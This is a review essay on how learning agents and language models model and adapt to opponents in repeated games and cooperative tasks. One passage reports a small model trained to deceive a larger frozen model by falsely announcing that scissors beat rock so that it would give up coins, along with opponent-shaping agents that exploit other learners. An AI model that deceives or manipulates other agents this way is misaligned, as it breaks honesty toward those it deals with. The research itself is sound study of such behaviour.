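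The extorters that Weis and colleagues trained are different because they also adapt. When two of them met, each pressed the other to cooperate more, and each partly gave way within the match. Weight updates then reinforced the more cooperative play because it earned more. Among predictive agents, cooperation rose within matches and over training.

This step has the weakest support. When Weis and colleagues repeated the experiment with reward-only agents, the pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The full mixed pool gave steadier results. Early in training with that pool, agents of both kinds tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more in later rounds, but they mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate.

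The idea that mutual extortion can turn into cooperation comes from earlier research on learning-aware agents, which take account of how others learn. The best-known early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (2018), calculates how an agent's behaviour will alter its opponent's next weight update. Agents using it learned tit-for-tat, but its designers had to assume that they knew the opponent's learning rule. Later methods divided the agents into fast, naive learners and slow ones that observe them. In the mixed pool, each network fills both roles, adapting quickly within a match and slowly through its weights, and the designers don't have to specify how the opponent learns.

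### Two changes that bring back defection

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation by removing each agent's need to infer what kind of opponent it faced. In one variant, they identified the opponent at the start of the match by giving the agent the full set of probabilities for a fixed strategy, or a row of zeros for another learner. In the other, they took the fixed strategies out of the pool, leaving only the other learner. Both variants ended in mutual defection.

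Giving agents more information about their partners made them cooperate less. This is the strongest evidence in the experiment, and it matches the prediction that labeling partners and using uniform opponents each remove the pressure to model partners.

An agent with labels doesn't have to infer strategies, but it also always knows when it is playing another learner, so it can keep a separate policy for those matches. Without labels, it may treat a learner that reciprocates much like a fixed strategy that reciprocates, and cooperate with both. Some of the cooperation could come from this confusion instead of from mutual extortion. The link-by-link experiments make the extortion account plausible, but they don't measure how much extortion contributes in the full pool. A further experiment could test this by telling agents only whether the opponent is a learner or a fixed strategy. They would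 still have to infer which fixed strategy they faced, but could no longer confuse learners with fixed strategies.

The variant without fixed strategies is also harder to interpret because Weis and colleagues replaced the predictive agents' initial training games with sequences of random moves. Those agents therefore lost their early experience of strategies as well as the varied pool of partners. Reward-only agents had no such initial training, and they defected too.

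### Cooks of different speeds

Mon-Williams and colleagues asked a similar question about cooperation, where the players share a reward and nobody gains from exploiting anyone. Their networks played Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks deliver as many soups as they can. The two jobs are putting ingredients in the pot and serving. The partner was a pair of pre-trained networks, one for each job, and the researchers varied how many steps it had to wait between actions. The wait for each job was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in tests.

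The learning agent had an extra action that told its partner which job to do, so a good agent should notice which job its partner is quick at and assign it that job. The agents learned to do this with partners they had not met. They delivered more soup than agents without memory or agents trained with a single partner, and their partners spent more time on the jobs they were faster at.

Mon-Williams and colleagues looked for a partner model inside the network by using linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speed at each job from the network's internal activations. At the start of an episode, the probes were no more accurate than they were on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner, and it rose highest for agents that had trained with varied partners and controlled the assignment of jobs.

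Surprisingly, agents in the comparison group that trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign jobs had the least information about partner speed in their memory, even less than agents that had trained with only one partner. Varied partners were therefore not enough, because the information also had to bear on a decision the agent could make.

Probe accuracy also rose for the single-partner agents, which had never had a reason to tell partners apart. A memory of recent events will contain traces of how often the partner acted, whether or not the network uses them. Finding this information in a network is therefore weak evidence for a partner model, and the differences between groups are the main evidence. But some of the gap between agents with and without control may come from what each had the chance to see. Agents with control could try the partner at both jobs early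 on, while for agents without control the partner changed jobs on a schedule, halfway through. Feeding identical recorded episodes to all the networks would separate this effect from differences in what the networks had learned.

The most convincing test was behavioural. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents on 600-step episodes in which the partner sometimes changed at an unpredictable moment. They then tested the agents with a change at step 300, always from a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients to one that was fast at serving. Soup production recovered after the change in all three kitchens, and the agents moved the new partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. The agents' memory states also came to resemble those from episodes with a fast server throughout.

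In a further experiment, "blind" agents could not observe their partner, only their own position, their orientation and what they were holding. The partner only prepared ingredients, and the share of its actions that were random ranged from none to all. Blind agents that had trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, against 5.8 for blind agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues interpret this as partner modelling too, but report no probe results for the blind agents. A simpler habit, such as fetching ingredients themselves whenever the pot fills too slowly, could explain the score. Whether that habit counts as a model of the partner or of the pot depends partly on how one defines a partner model.

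These partner models were also simple, consisting mostly of two speeds. The partners never learned, so they had no expectations of the agent for it to model. The researchers also had to tune the agent's speed to get the effect. When the agent could act faster than the speed they chose, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner, and when it was slower, it struggled to learn at all. They kept the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so the results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how reliably.

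### Language models that play themselves

A language model has already been trained on human text, and usually to be helpful, so the same pressures might affect it differently. Most of the relevant work uses self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. The copies improve as the model does, but at any moment they differ little from one another. If language models behave like the small networks, self-play in a social dilemma should end in mutual defection.

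*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports that whatever cooperative habits language models had picked up from text did not survive ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the moves relabelled A and B so that the models would not recognise it. In that game, all the models cooperated to some extent at first, then drifted to greedy play. In a bargaining game with messages, the players told each other the truth about their private information and then each demanded everything.

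Adding earlier versions of the model as opponents did not help by itself. Every run with such a pool still ended in greedy play, scoring 1.0 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma. Past copies of one learner apparently do not provide the kind of variety that random fixed strategies do, though this experiment did not train a language model against a pool like that of Weis and colleagues.

Piche and colleagues got reciprocity by putting it into the training rule. Their method, Advantage Alignment, is a form of opponent shaping, meaning training that takes account of how one's behaviour changes the other player's. Ordinary training reinforces each move in proportion to its advantage, the amount by which it beat expectations. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

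A¹(t) + βγ · A²(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A¹(k), summed over all earlier times k

where A² is the other player's advantage and γ is a discount that gives recent moves more weight. If agent 1 has been doing well lately, the sum is positive, and training reinforces moves that are also good for agent 2. If agent 1 has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training reinforces moves that hurt agent 2. The resulting models cooperated with cooperators and punished defectors, averaging 2.96 a round with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation pays 3. Two of eight runs still became greedy, and all three attempts on another model, Olmo 3, broke down. This reciprocity was designed, so it does little to support the view that varied partners are enough.

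The same experiments showed that training can easily teach a model to exploit a fixed opponent. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, run at low reasoning effort. In the bargaining game, each player holds rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins ten times as highly as the other does. The small model learned to announce that scissors beat rock, and the large one gave up coins as a result. This does not show that the small model could model opponents, because it faced only one and could store the trick in its weights without working out whom it was facing. When the frozen opponent was instead a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the small model found nothing to exploit and ended up cooperating.

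In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one model to steer another's learning. Both were copies of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, playing a prisoner's dilemma with one-word moves. One, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games and could read a running count of past outcomes, so its training rewarded moves that changed what the other model learned. When two ordinary learners played each other, both ended up defecting and earned 1.00 a round. A shaper earned 3.96 a round against an ordinary learner, which earned 0.10.

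The victim of Press and Dyson's extorter does best by complying, but the shaper's victim could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. Its training had led it away from that strategy, as the shaper first kept it cooperating and then slowly cooperated less itself. Shaping can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, a game in which both players gain if they coordinate on the riskier option, a shaper raised both players' scores from 1.30 to 3.96. The danger of exploitation applies mainly to agents whose weights keep changing as a result of their encounters, and the evidence comes from one small model.

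### What carried over to other tasks

Self-play has a better record at teaching general reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game, with one model playing both sides. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Training on 25,000 example games played by a stronger model raised it to only 39.7 per cent. Models with more prior training gained much less from self-play. An instruction-tuned Llama improved by 2.0 points, and a model already trained to reason improved by 1.4.

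Training against changing opponents seems to have mattered. A model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning improved less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its exploiting fixed patterns. Training against random opponents collapsed. The self-play model also did well on games it had not trained on. Across six games, three of them new, it won 59.5 per cent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 18.7 per cent for the untrained base model. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6 per cent without any of this training, so ordinary training might have produced much of the same gain.

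Liu and colleagues did not test for partner models. They say that pattern recognition was among the habits that developed in play, and the model's output in their poker example does describe an opponent. It states that the other player held a king in both earlier rounds and concludes that this player has an aggressive style. It then suggests betting with the model's own jack, the worst card, to take advantage of an opponent who calls a lot. This only resembles opponent modelling. Two rounds are very little evidence of a player's style, and bluffing is the wrong plan against someone who calls a lot, because a bluff makes money only if the opponent folds.

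*MARSHAL* (2025) used self-play in both cooperative and competitive games, and reports that the skills carried over to general systems in which several models work together. In *GIFT* (2026), the choice of training opponent mainly affected performance in the game itself and had a relatively small effect on general benchmarks. A small model succeeded in 75 per cent of noughts and crosses games after training against Qwen3-14B, compared with 46 per cent after training against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither result shows that a model got better at working out who it was dealing with.

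Xie and colleagues tested that more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good play against programmed opponents, and its play improved in several settings while its predictions of the opponent stayed weak. They then trained it on the opponents' true move probabilities. Its predictions improved when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings, but became less accurate when the model had to infer these from the history of play. The experiment doesn't test the method Weis and colleagues used, because the model learned by imitating correct answers rather than by reinforcement learning in a varied pool. But it does show that training a language model to predict its opponents can fail to teach it to infer their type and settings.

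Varied training should also help with zero-shot coordination, in which independently trained agents must work together without practice. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report that more diverse training partners often fail to produce agents that cope reliably with new ones. They instead blocked off some states of the game during training, which creates many virtual versions of the game and exposes the agent to a wide range of poorly playing partners. Agents trained this way worked better with unfamiliar partners, including people. So variety may still be what helps, but adding more partners does not guarantee useful variety.

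Frontier language models do not automatically get this ability from their existing training. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them in very small games, each designed to isolate one difficulty of coordination. The agents struggled, largely because they misunderstood the problem and reasoned poorly about their partners' beliefs.

Yet in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got the best results so far on Overcooked V2, a successor to the cooking game, using language models that had no varied partners to practise with. The models wrote a program to play the game, tested it against itself and revised the code, without any change to their own weights. This is evidence against the idea that cooperating well with strangers requires practice with varied partners. It may not be evidence against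 the idea that such practice produces partner models, because a program can work well with a stranger by playing sensibly and predictably, without representing the stranger.

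## The view that training data supplies the abilities

A third view is that language models get their social abilities from their training data, and that repeated play only gives them an occasion to use those abilities. The coding agents that cooked well with strangers had not practised with varied partners, but the models behind them had been trained on an enormous amount of text.

The argument starts from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Much of that text records people dealing with one another. Suppose a seller writes that £500 is her final offer and the buyer starts to walk away. Whether she then writes "all right, 450" depends on whether she was bluffing, and her earlier messages contain clues. A model that uses those clues predicts the text better, so training pushes it towards working out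 what people want and believe. The text also covers strategy directly, from poker manuals to decades of research on the prisoner's dilemma.

Pretraining on text would explain how agents could write notes on their opponents within 100 hands of poker, even without strategy advice. By the standards of reinforcement learning, 100 hands is almost no experience. The predictive networks that Weis and colleagues trained played 600,000 matches. Those networks weren't trained on text, though, so pretraining on text can't be the only source of opponent modelling, and the view is a claim only about language models.

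### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a theory of how this could work. If GPT-3 reads "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", it gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody trained it to learn from examples. In their account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that governs how the text unfolds. A model has to infer the concept to predict the text well, and it does the same with a prompt:

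p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average over all the concepts the model knows, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. As the number of examples n grows, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks like exp(n·r), where r is negative. Xie, Liang and colleagues prove this on the condition that each example reveals more about the concept than the prompt's odd format obscures. (Real biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name.)

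If the hidden concept is a type of player, the formula describes an opponent model. In the earlier example of tit-for-tat and the coin-flipper, the coin-flipper's relative weight halves each time the opponent copies the agent's last move, so r is −log 2, or about −0.69. After four copied moves, the probability that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat is 16/17, so the predicted chance of a fifth is 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34, or about 97 per cent.

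Training data affects the odds a model starts with. There are whole books about tit-for-tat but very little about coin-flippers. If a model starts with odds of nine to one in favour of tit-for-tat, a single copied move raises the probability of that strategy to 18/19, or about 95 per cent. That is slightly higher than the probability after four copied moves from even odds. An observer would see the model recognise its opponent almost at once, and might attribute this to learning during the match even though most of the knowledge came from books.

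The proof assumes that the right concept is among those the model learned in training, so it does not cover an opponent of an unfamiliar type. Albrecht and Stone's warning about incomplete lists of types raises a similar problem. The proof also assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that a fairly simple statistical process produced the text. The theory is best taken as an idealised description, because real models depart from it. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models violated the martingale property, which requires that a Bayesian's predictions not drift on average as it extends a sequence with its own guesses. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs without first reasoning in writing.

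### What GPT-4 could do after ten rounds

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known early experiments on repeated games. The experiments tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, though the 2023 preprint covered only the OpenAI models. All five models date from 2022 or 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

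The models played 144 types of game in which two players each choose between two options. Each match lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history so far, and labeled the options J and F to avoid familiar names. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning first.

Akata and colleagues scored each player by what it earned as a share of the most it could have earned if both sides had played in its favour. Overall scores ranged from 0.697 for Llama 2 to 0.854 for GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 0.992 in games where the same outcome suits both players and 0.871 in the prisoner's dilemma family. It scored lower in "biased" games, where the players gain by matching but prefer different options (0.798), and in games where both do better by settling for their second-best outcome (0.763).

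In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 responded to a single defection by defecting for the rest of the match, even against a partner that cooperated in every later round. Defecting against such a partner scored better, earning 10 points a round instead of 8. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it still defected throughout. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again, in round three according to the preprint. GPT-4 was evidently already able to forgive a defection, but did so only when the prompt gave it a reason.

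In another game, the Battle of the Sexes, the two players prefer different options but score only if they match. If both choose the first option, one gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose the second, the payoffs are reversed. People often take turns between the two options. Against a partner that alternated, GPT-4 chose its favourite every time and averaged 5 points a round, whereas taking turns would have averaged 8.5.

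However, GPT-4 could detect the pattern. When asked to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round five onwards, or from round three when the prompt presented it as an observer of someone else's game. Akata and colleagues then had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this method, GPT-4 began to take turns from round five (round six in the preprint).

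In another experiment, 195 people played both games against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. With the prediction step, the people and the model coordinated more often in the Battle of the Sexes, and the people scored higher. Mutual cooperation rose slightly in the prisoner's dilemma, but scores did not. People were also more likely to think they were playing another person.

These results fit the pretraining view, because changing the prompt brought out turn-taking without extra training or play. But GPT-4 still needed to see several rounds before it could predict its partner, and pretraining could not have supplied what it learned from those rounds.

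### Do model families have their own habits?

If models get their social behaviour from training, they should already have recognisable ways of playing when they enter a game. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, argue that they do, and call these habits strategic fingerprints. Their prisoner's dilemma tournaments pitted small models from OpenAI and Google against ten classic strategies. How well each strategy scored in one phase determined whether it gained or lost copies in the next.

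The models differed most when each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2.2 per cent of the time, and its numbers grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated 95.7 per cent of the time and died out. Each tournament ran only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

A model could have played as Gemini did by remembering a textbook result about match length. Let δ be the chance of another round. Against an opponent that never forgives a defection, steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average and steady defection earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation does at least as well only if δ is at least 1/2. In the harshest tournament δ was 1/4, which gives 4 points for cooperating and 5.33 for defecting. The prompt also contained the standard payoffs, and GPT-4o mini named the prisoner's dilemma in one of its explanations.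 Payne and Alloui-Cros therefore go too far when they say that the uncertain match length, a random player and contests between language models made memorised answers of little use.

Language models are not such unfamiliar opponents either. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model 50 times what it would do in the opening round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, with the options labelled L and R. Several answers matched strategies that already had names. GPT-4o played GRIM, which cooperates only as long as both players have cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, which defects only in the round after the opponent has exploited it.

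A model family's habits do not seem to last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The table compares how often models in the three studies cooperated after an opponent defected. The first two columns count only cases where the model itself had just cooperated.

| Developer | Payne and Alloui-Cros, three-model contest | Pal and colleagues | Affonso |
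|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, 62.6% | Claude Sonnet 4, 0% | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, 47.3% | GPT-4o, 0% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0% | Gemini 3 Pro, 2.8% |

Claude's early reputation for forgiveness did not carry over to later models. In Affonso's data, overall cooperation also changed between generations, falling from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) had earlier found a similar change between two generations of Meta's models. Llama 2 forgave occasional defections, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate.

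Even a single model can behave differently in different experiments. Pal and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play ten-round games of known length against five models, including itself, and it cooperated in every round. Affonso found that the same model cooperated only 14.3 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated. Affonso pooled several kinds of cooperation game, shuffled the labels and used a setting that makes answers more random, so the results don't contradict each other outright, but they make it hard to attribute a single habit to a model, let alone to a developer.

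Affonso attributes the models' competence to pretraining and their willingness to cooperate to later training. The models scored similarly in coordination games and in games that test depth of reasoning, as expected if they were trained on much the same text. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its rate than its size was. However, the evidence is observational. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, while the other 16 also played each other, so some of the gap between Anthropic's cheap and expensive models may come from differences in their opponents.

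Other results also suggest that later training matters. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado found that models with explicit reasoning cooperated less than models without it and were less willing to punish those who broke norms. Human text alone therefore does not determine how a model treats its partners. This modifies the pretraining view without refuting it, because later training also happens before the model meets any particular opponent. Training to collaborate is also one candidate explanation for how isolated OpenAI agents organised themselves in July 2026.

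### False-belief stories

Recall and inference are hard to tell apart. In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did well on false-belief stories, which ask what someone believes after missing a piece of information. In one, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. Kosinski argued that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. Tomer Ullman replied that trivial changes broke the performance. When the bag was transparent, Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that Sam expected chocolate, so it seemed to be completing a story from its training data.

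Akata and colleagues note that GPT-4 then did well on variants that GPT-3.5 had failed. This is some evidence of inference, but every published variant can end up in the training text of later models. Repeated games partly avoid this problem because an experimenter can give each opponent new behaviour.

### What reading cannot supply

A model's training data may describe thousands of players who fold too often, but it doesn't identify the player now on the model's left as one of them. The model has to infer that during play, and GPT-4's predictions in the Battle of the Sexes show it making this kind of inference over a few rounds.

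Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had models play against 240 established strategies and sometimes switched the opponent's strategy mid-match. The models responded within a few rounds. A script fixed in advance could not have done this, but a rule as simple as tit-for-tat could, because it responds to any change in one round without modeling its opponent. Asking the models to predict the new opponent's moves would be more informative than watching them react.

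Defenders of the pretraining view can accept all this. In the formula of Xie, Liang and colleagues, training supplies the types of player and their starting probabilities, and play supplies the evidence for choosing among them. So if "knowledge" includes facts about the opponent, it is false that interaction *only* calls up existing knowledge. It is much more plausible that training gives models the ability to infer such facts. It is still disputed whether they can infer a type of player that was absent from their training data.

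### Tests that could separate recall from inference

Relabelling the actions is the easiest test and a common one. GPT-4's refusal to forgive and its failure to take turns largely persisted when Akata and colleagues changed the letters, the order of the options, the currency and the cover story, so its behaviour did not depend on words such as "defect". But new labels don't disguise payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model may recognise from its training data. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models (2026)* combines relabelled actions with a more useful comparison, between an opponent that stays the same and one that changes from round to round. Any difference in play would show how much a model relies on information about a particular partner.

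Less familiar versions of a game are a stronger test of this view. Pal and colleagues asked models to respond to the last two rounds instead of one, a case that little published work covers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced strategies that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves and that no opponent can beat by deviating. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 did not. This suggests that at least some models can produce sound strategies when there are few to copy.

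Filbry and colleagues tested models on invented protein classes and experiments, linked by random probabilities. Models that could reason in writing calculated the correct probabilities exactly. They had certainly read about Bayes' rule but could not have read the answers anywhere, so they plausibly learned the method in pretraining and took the facts from the prompt. Identifying a real opponent is harder, because the model isn't given a list of possible types.

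Testing base models, which have had pretraining but no later training, would show what pretraining contributes by itself. If a base model and its finished version predicted opponents equally well but cooperated at different rates, that would directly support Affonso's division between competence and willingness. Affonso cites a similar comparison using moral dilemmas, in which later training amplified biases such as a preference for inaction. Moral dilemmas have no opponent to predict, so that comparison supports only the part of the division about willingness.

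The most direct test uses opponents unlike any in human text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, 2026) programmed rock-paper-scissors players with hidden rules and asked seven model configurations to identify them from records of 100 to 1,000 rounds. Some players chose moves using fixed odds, and others responded to earlier moves. A standard statistical method, choosing the candidate that made the record most probable, was right every time. The models made many errors, and longer records did not improve their accuracy and often lowered it. All except GPT-5 were significantly worse at identifying players that responded to earlier moves than players that used fixed odds.

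An experimenter who checked only the overall mix of rock, paper and scissors would also have mistaken some of the models' errors for an understanding of their opponents. In 41.8 per cent of the 282 cases where the models picked the wrong strategy, that strategy's mix was within 2 percentage points of the opponent's actual mix.

This counts against the idea that more play automatically produces better opponent models. Its implications for reading are less clear. Wang and colleagues also removed the second player and the game, leaving only a sequence to continue, and models still struggled when each item depended on many earlier ones. The models may therefore struggle because the patterns are complicated, rather than because they lack a familiar type of person to compare the player with.

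An experiment could separate these explanations by holding complexity constant. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that responds in a fixed way to the previous round has two choices for each of four outcomes, which makes 16 possible rules. Tit-for-tat, one of these rules, has a vast literature, while the rule of cooperating only after both players have defected is far less famous. The experimenter could show a model records of play in which all four outcomes occur equally often, and count how many rounds it needs to predict each player. A model that relies only on these records should need about the same number for all 16 rules. The more it relies on what it read in training, the fewer rounds it should need for the famous rules compared with the others.

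## The view that agents predict others without adapting to them

Predicting another player quickly helps an agent only if the agent then changes its own play. On the fourth view, language models often fail to make that change. They can predict what another agent will do but take little account of it when choosing their own actions, so tests that measure only prediction overstate how well agents deal with one another.

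In *Position*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, Matthew Riemer and colleagues argue that a language model's answer to a question about an opponent may have nothing to do with how it plays. When a person says that an opponent will play rock, we assume that this expectation guides the person's own move, but according to Riemer and colleagues, we can't assume the same of a language model. Most theory-of-mind tests for language models consist of questions about the beliefs or actions of others and don't have the model make a move itself.

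### Separate scores for predicting and adapting

Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind. They score it by the error over T rounds:

L = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Here a₁ to a_T are the other agent's actual moves, and â₁ to â_T are the predicted ones. The function φ converts moves into whatever the tester wants to compare, such as goals or emotions, and D is the distance between the two results. In the paper's experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged, and D is the percentage of moves the model predicted incorrectly.

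*Functional* theory of mind is the ability to choose well given how the other agent behaves. Its score is regret, the amount an agent loses by not playing the best possible policy against that partner:

Δ = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over rounds 1 to T

The agent earned rₜ in round t, and the best policy would have earned r*ₜ.

The second formula doesn't contain a prediction, so an agent can have almost no regret without representing its partner's mind, or even the partner itself. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they want to define a capability, regardless of the mechanism that produces it. But a good functional score is therefore not evidence of theory of mind in Premack and Woodruff's sense. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the distinction as a case of the "knowing-doing gap", a wider problem in which a model's statements don't match its actions.

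### One hundred rounds against rock

The idea came from a surprisingly bad result in rock-paper-scissors. Riemer and colleagues had open models play 100 rounds against an opponent that always chose rock, and the models chose all three moves about equally often. In the main experiment, the opponent played the same move every round, either rock, paper or scissors.

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock is to always play paper, which earns 1 point a round. A player that mixes the three moves evenly wins, ties and loses equally often, so it averages 0 points and its regret is 1 point a round.

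Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, predicted 96.8 per cent of its opponent's moves correctly, but its regret was 0.971 points a round, which is indistinguishable from random play. If it had always played the best reply to its own prediction, its regret would have been about 0.048. When the opponent plays rock, wrongly predicting scissors leads to playing rock, a tie that scores 1 point less than a win, and wrongly predicting paper leads to playing scissors, a defeat that scores 2 points less. A wrong prediction therefore loses about 1.5 points on average, and with 3.2 per cent of predictions wrong, the regret would be 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 a round.

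For comparison, Riemer and colleagues wrote a simple learner that keeps a table of how well each move has done after each combination of previous moves. It starts with high estimates for moves it hasn't tried, so it tries them all early. Nobody gave it the payoffs, and it lost only 0.083 a round, or about 8 points over the match.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
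|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Pretraining teaches models to predict the next item after "rock, rock, rock", so Llama-2 could do this without treating the sequence as anyone's behaviour. When Riemer and colleagues asked Mixtral for the prediction as an ordinary question, its accuracy fell from 96.7 to 59.6 per cent. When they had it reason in writing first, accuracy fell to 33.5 per cent, about what guessing among three moves would achieve. These older models may therefore have had one habit for continuing sequences and another for answering questions, rather than a single expectation about the opponent that they then ignored.

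Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, slightly lowered the prediction score and slightly raised the playing score in all three sizes of Llama-2.

### Telling the model the next move

If the problem is that agents don't connect prediction to action, putting the prediction in the prompt should help. The predict-first prompt that got GPT-4 to take turns helped Mixtral somewhat, reducing its regret from 0.881 with a plain question to 0.643. But acting on the predictions in the prompt would have reduced it to 0.119.

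Riemer and colleagues then included the opponent's actual next move in Llama-3 70B's prompt. The model still lost 0.238 a round, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed earning as much as possible. Even with this information, it did worse than the table-based learner did from experience.

A model trained to be considerate might refuse to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting is the best reply to a partner who always cooperates. Considerateness doesn't explain poor replies in the Battle of the Sexes, because both players do better by matching. In that game, Llama-3 lost 1.343 points a round when told its partner's move, compared with 0.211 for the table-based learner.

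Riemer and colleagues attribute the failure to adapt to the difficulty of reasoning over a long prompt, and one result supports this. In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3 did well when its prompt included either the history of play or the payoffs, but poorly when it included both. Its regret fell from 0.767 to 0.206 when they removed the history, and to 0.241 when they removed the payoffs.

### How newer models do

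Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mixtral date from 2023 and 2024, and their failure at such an easy game is weak evidence about current systems. The result is already different for the Qwen model in the last row of the table, which had learned to reason in writing from the output of DeepSeek-R1. It beat the table-based learner while predicting only 63.7 per cent of moves correctly, so it acted much better than it predicted, the reverse of Llama-2's problem.

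Against partners that responded to its moves in the style of tit-for-tat, the same model did very well in the Battle of the Sexes but badly in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma it predicted 88.9 per cent of such a partner's moves but lost 4.789 points a round, compared with 0.248 for the table-based learner. Predicting the partner's next move is little help in choosing one's own in this game, because defecting earns more in the current round whatever the partner does, while steady cooperation earns more over a long match with tit-for-tat. Choosing well depends on predicting how the partner will respond to one's own move.

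*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that newer models do adapt. The researchers had four reasoning models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, and compared the results with those of 411 people who had played the same programs. Some programs followed a fixed pattern nine times out of ten, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's previous move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat these programs more often than people did, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

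The general claim that language models predict others without adapting to them is out of date. These models adapted to an unfamiliar player within one game, with no notes file and no special training. Llama-2 had played the same game at random.

However, neither people nor models could exploit the most complex patterned program. Both also did worse against programs that looked for patterns in their opponents' play and countered them. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't handle the growing record of play.

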